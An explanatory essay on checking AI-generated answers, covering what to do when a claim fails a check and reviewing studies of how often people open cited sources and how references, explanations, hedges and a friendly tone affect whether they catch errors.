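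The judges in these three recent studies had to decide from the arguments and, in some cases, the problem itself. A reader of an AI answer can also open the source. She could give the planning answer to a model from another company, ask which claim is most likely to be wrong and which official page would show it, and then read that page. If the objection is baseless, she has learned little, because she doesn't know how often this model finds real mistakes. An evaluator could measure that by planting one error in each of 100 correct answers and counting how often the model picks it.

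### What to do after a failed check

When a claim fails the check, the first step is to find out why. FRC notes that errors found in an audit often share a feature, such as a location or a period, and the auditor may then examine every item with that feature. An auditor can treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work to show that it doesn't affect the other items. Readers are probably much quicker to excuse a mistake as a slip.

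For an AI answer, the choice comes down to this:

1. **Correct the claim and keep the answer** if the cause affects only that claim and the conclusion still follows from the corrected version. If the claim is true and only its citation is bad, replace the citation.
2. **Widen the check** if other claims could share the cause. Check every consequential claim that relies on the same source, the same search or the same kind of reasoning. If the cause is unknown, check all the consequential claims.
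3. **Discard the answer** if the conclusion no longer follows, if the wider check finds another consequential error, or if the wider check would take longer than starting again from a primary source.

An invented source is a reason to check more of the answer. The PCAOB similarly asks auditors to think more broadly about the accounts when they find fraud rather than an ordinary mistake. But one bad link isn't enough reason to discard an answer, because its claims may still be true.

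An evaluator should keep the original failure in his results even after correcting the text. He should also record the wider check separately from his random sample. He chose the claims in the wider check because a similar claim had already failed, so including them in the sample would make the error rate look too high.

If the woman had asked her question in June, she would have corrected the deadline to 3 August, and the "yes" would still have been right. The mistake came from applying a general rule to a special kind of application, which could also have affected the claims about the fee, the documents and the costs. So she would have checked those claims in the guidance for householders, found them correct and used the corrected answer. In September the "yes" is wrong too, so she should discard the answer and ask the council about a smaller extension.

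## What people do when they can check

Opening a link in an AI answer takes seconds, but in experiments most people don't open most of the links, and many open none.

### How often people open the sources

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and judge whether the answers were accurate. Nobody told the students to look at the references. The researchers recorded how often the students hovered over a reference, which usually opens a preview, and how often they clicked on one. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' average satisfaction ratings were still above 4 out of 5 for most systems.

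This is a very small study of systems from July 2025, and cursor movements don't show everything a person reads. It is also unclear whether the 12% click rate is a share of references or of answers. In another part of the study, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If students opened 12% of the references, that is about one per answer, which could be enough for a simple question. If they opened references for only 12% of answers, they opened none for about seven out of eight.

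*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", an imaginary AI system whose replies the researchers had prepared. Four of the eight replies included links. 189 people (61%) never clicked on any, while 45 clicked on at least one link in all four replies. Overall, people clicked on a link in 26% of the replies that had them.

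In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with access to a chatbot and a web search button, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of these people, 82 opened at least one page outside AI tools on every question, and 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people looked elsewhere, but people who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to look.

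The participants had agreed to install tracking software, and many others dropped out when they learned it was required. Every page also had a search button. For both reasons, the study probably overstates how often people check in everyday life.

Better evidence would come from ordinary use. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) is the registration of a field experiment that uses a browser extension to change the Google results about 1,500 people see. The plan is to measure how AI summaries affect visits to other websites, but the registration contains no results. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, point out that only search companies can test designs on their live products, and think those companies are unlikely to publish the results.

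### What references and explanations do

Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults AI search answers on nine topics, including inflation, gun control and vaccine schedules. Some people saw no references, and others saw a mixture of valid references and broken or invented ones. References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid references were as effective as valid ones. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results. The paper's text gives the direction and statistical significance of these effects but not their size. References significantly raised trust on only three of the nine individual topics.

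The researchers changed the references but not the answers, so their experiment shows that bad references produce as much trust as good ones. It doesn't show that bad references lead people to believe false claims.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports a similar test with a commercial chatbot, whose answers had zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. Trust was lower when people checked the citations, which suggests that some noticed the random ones. But people may also have checked because they already had doubts.

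Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted an answer, which matters more than whether they said they trusted it. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each person saw right and wrong answers with and without an explanation, and with and without links to three relevant pages. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What Theta showed | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
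|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources alone cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right answers by six, though the increase wasn't statistically significant by itself. When an explanation appeared alongside the sources, most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers disappeared.

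Whether sources or explanations help people answer more questions correctly depends on how often the system is right. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 47.7% with an explanation alone. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 69% correctly with sources and 72% with an explanation. A company that tracked only overall accuracy could therefore conclude that explanations help more than sources, while its users became worse at rejecting mistakes.

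Opening a source roughly doubled the time people spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't use them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may account for only part of the difference.

People were also more careful when an answer contradicted itself. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers with contradictions like this 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so something else about those questions could account for part of the gap.

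### Hedges, warnings and a friendly tone

Li and Aral also tested highlighting that showed how confident the AI system was in different parts of an answer, with orange for low confidence and green for high. Highlighting lowered trust even when people saw both colours, and lowered it more when they saw only orange. The lower trust did not lead people to check more. Those who saw the highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the results.

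Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit from colour-coded highlighting. In their experiments, people making decisions with AI search relied on it too much when it was wrong, and the highlighting helped them detect errors and decide more accurately. This is consistent with Li and Aral's result, because lower trust is useful when the claim is wrong. In both studies, the colours showed how uncertain a claim was, rather than how much depended on it.

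Hedged wording can help too. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which first-person hedges lowered trust in AI and made users more accurate. Such hedges are useful only if a model uses them more when it is likely to be wrong, and models often don't.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies for evidence on AI advisers that organisations offer, such as an airline's chatbot. Few of the studies tested such advisers directly. Most measured whether people acted on an answer, and fewer measured whether they doubted it or checked it. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, so measuring use alone doesn't show whether people had doubts.

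General warnings did poorly in the review. A notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers with AI help. The researchers tried a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. With each, people accepted less wrong advice in at least some conditions, but the changes generally didn't help them both rely on good advice and reject bad advice. Some people became more confident after making a poor choice.

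More specific warnings seem to work better. In one study, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. For the planning answer, such a warning might be "This system often misses the shorter deadline for house extensions". The woman could act on that, but she has probably seen "AI can make mistakes" too often to notice it.

A friendly tone may make it harder for people to reject a chatbot's mistakes. Yazan and colleagues gave people the same chatbot answers in either a neutral or a warm style. The warm answers began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a person would agree with it were about twice as high with the warm style (p = 0.03). Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people looked at other sources.

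This evidence is fairly weak, and it would be premature to make chatbots colder because of it. When right and wrong answers were combined, warmth had no statistically significant effect on how often people agreed with the chatbot. Warmth also didn't significantly reduce people's accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who followed the warm chatbot to a wrong answer might otherwise have picked a different wrong one. Blanchard and colleagues also list an experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, who concluded that politeness made people less susceptible to a chatbot's errors.

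### Passages, full documents and AI explanations

Irons and colleagues compared three ways to help people check AI answers. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the question and the AI's answer, and the third saw only an explanation by an AI model.

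| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The estimates in the last row follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who read the AI explanations caught only about half as many mistakes as the others. Their accuracy stayed high because they accepted nearly all the right answers. They were as confident as the other groups.

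The result partly reflects how the researchers produced the explanations. They instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes produced arguments against a wrong answer anyway. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people believe an AI is checking an answer that it was told to defend. A model with neutral instructions might have helped participants more.

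The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with an AI explanation, and possibly more accurate than people with the three paragraphs.

For a short factual claim, a designer has good reason to show the relevant passages instead of an AI's argument for the answer. The passages should link to the whole document, because a search based on the words of a wrong answer can easily find text that seems to support it. The experiment provides little evidence about how many people would open the passages in normal use, because the researchers excluded participants who didn't seem to use the material.

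In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried showing the evidence before the answer. They had watched five people use an ordinary chatbot with tables of evidence beside it, and these people tended to anchor on the answer and trust the tables too much. Six people with food science experience then used the new system, and some inspected the evidence before revealing the answer. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that this helped them catch more errors. Participants couldn't verify information that was missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge, a limit that would apply to any such display.

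### Asking the same chatbot again

Some people who want to check an answer ask the chatbot whether it is right. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people do this in a smaller study before their main experiment. Each person answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 cases, the person gave the same final answer both times. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they felt more confident partly because ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

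People who check an answer by asking the same chatbot again are treating one source as two. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of deadline questions wrong and, when asked again, repeats a wrong answer 80% of the time and a right one 95% of the time. Someone who hears the same deadline twice should lower their estimate of the chance of a mistake only from 10% to 8.6%. If they instead found the same deadline on an independent page that would confirm a wrong deadline 5% of the time and a right one 95% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 0.6%. These rates are made up, but the comparison holds whenever a chatbot tends to repeat its mistakes.

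In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to send the chatbot further messages and less likely to consult other sources. So the people most inclined to accept a wrong answer were also the least likely to find outside evidence against it.

Asking again was of some use in that experiment, since people who sent more messages were slightly more accurate. This may be because of how the researchers obtained the wrong answers. They ran the model on each question until it had produced both a right and a wrong answer, so it could have given the right one when people asked again. A mistake that the model makes every time, as it might with the six-month deadline, would be much harder to correct this way.

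Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with a different AI tool, because people who used other AI tools were more accurate. But each person did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. So the people who used other tools may have been more accurate because of other traits, not because they used the tools.

Opening ordinary web pages didn't predict accuracy either. This isn't a fair test of web search in general, because the researchers deliberately wrote questions on which online sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results. Opening more pages doesn't help much if the reader can't tell which one has the right answer.

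### Whether it is careless not to check

Low click rates can be a sensible response to the time and effort that checking takes, and not only a sign of carelessness. Under the rule given earlier, a check is worthwhile only if the expected loss it prevents outweighs that time and effort.

In most of these experiments, people lost almost nothing by giving a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75 whatever they answered, so opening a source took about a minute and earned nothing. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour and offered 10p per question for accuracy, which equals 29 seconds' pay at that wage. If a check raised the chance of a right answer by 13 percentage points, the gap Kim and colleagues found when Theta was wrong, it would earn about a penny. Judged by money alone, the 63 people who never opened an ordinary web page made a better choice than the 82 who always did.

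Checking less doesn't always lead to worse results. Yazan and colleagues describe a study in which people using a chatbot to choose between options visited fewer websites than people using Google, but did no worse.

People may be careless about checking, since they don't seem to weigh the effort against the benefits. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people checked mostly out of habit, although they were somewhat more likely to open web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues also describe a study of medical questions in which people with an AI assistant could consult other sources but still did worse overall than people without one.

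People might also weigh the effort of checking sensibly but misjudge how likely an error is. If invented references make an answer seem reliable, someone who skips the check may be acting reasonably on bad information. In that case, the system's designer deserves more of the blame than the reader.

Courts and tribunals expect lawyers to check AI answers more carefully than customers do. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Lawyers who file invented cases get much less sympathy, because checking cases is part of their job.

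Click rates alone can't settle the dispute. Suppose each of the six claims in the planning answer had a link. The woman could open five of them, a click rate of 83%, and still miss the mistake in the deadline. Opening only the link for the deadline would give her a rate of 17%, but she would have checked the right claim.

A better experiment would record which claims people check, and vary both the stakes and the effort of checking. For example, participants could receive an answer with six claims and lose £5 if they accepted a wrong deadline but only 10p if they accepted a wrong fee. Some sources could also be slower to open than others. People who weigh the possible loss against the time needed to check would mostly check the deadline, and would check less as the sources became slower. Careless people would skip the deadline about as often as the fee. Researchers could separate carelessness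 from misplaced trust by asking participants beforehand how likely each claim was to be wrong. To find out how skipped checks affect people in real life, researchers would also need records of which sources people opened and what happened to those people afterwards.

The same experiment could test whether people make fewer serious mistakes when told to check the most consequential claim first. This advice follows from the arithmetic of expected losses, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. The nearest evidence would come from studies that compare how people treat different kinds of claim, such as a deadline and a background detail, but Blanchard and colleagues found none that varied the kind of content.
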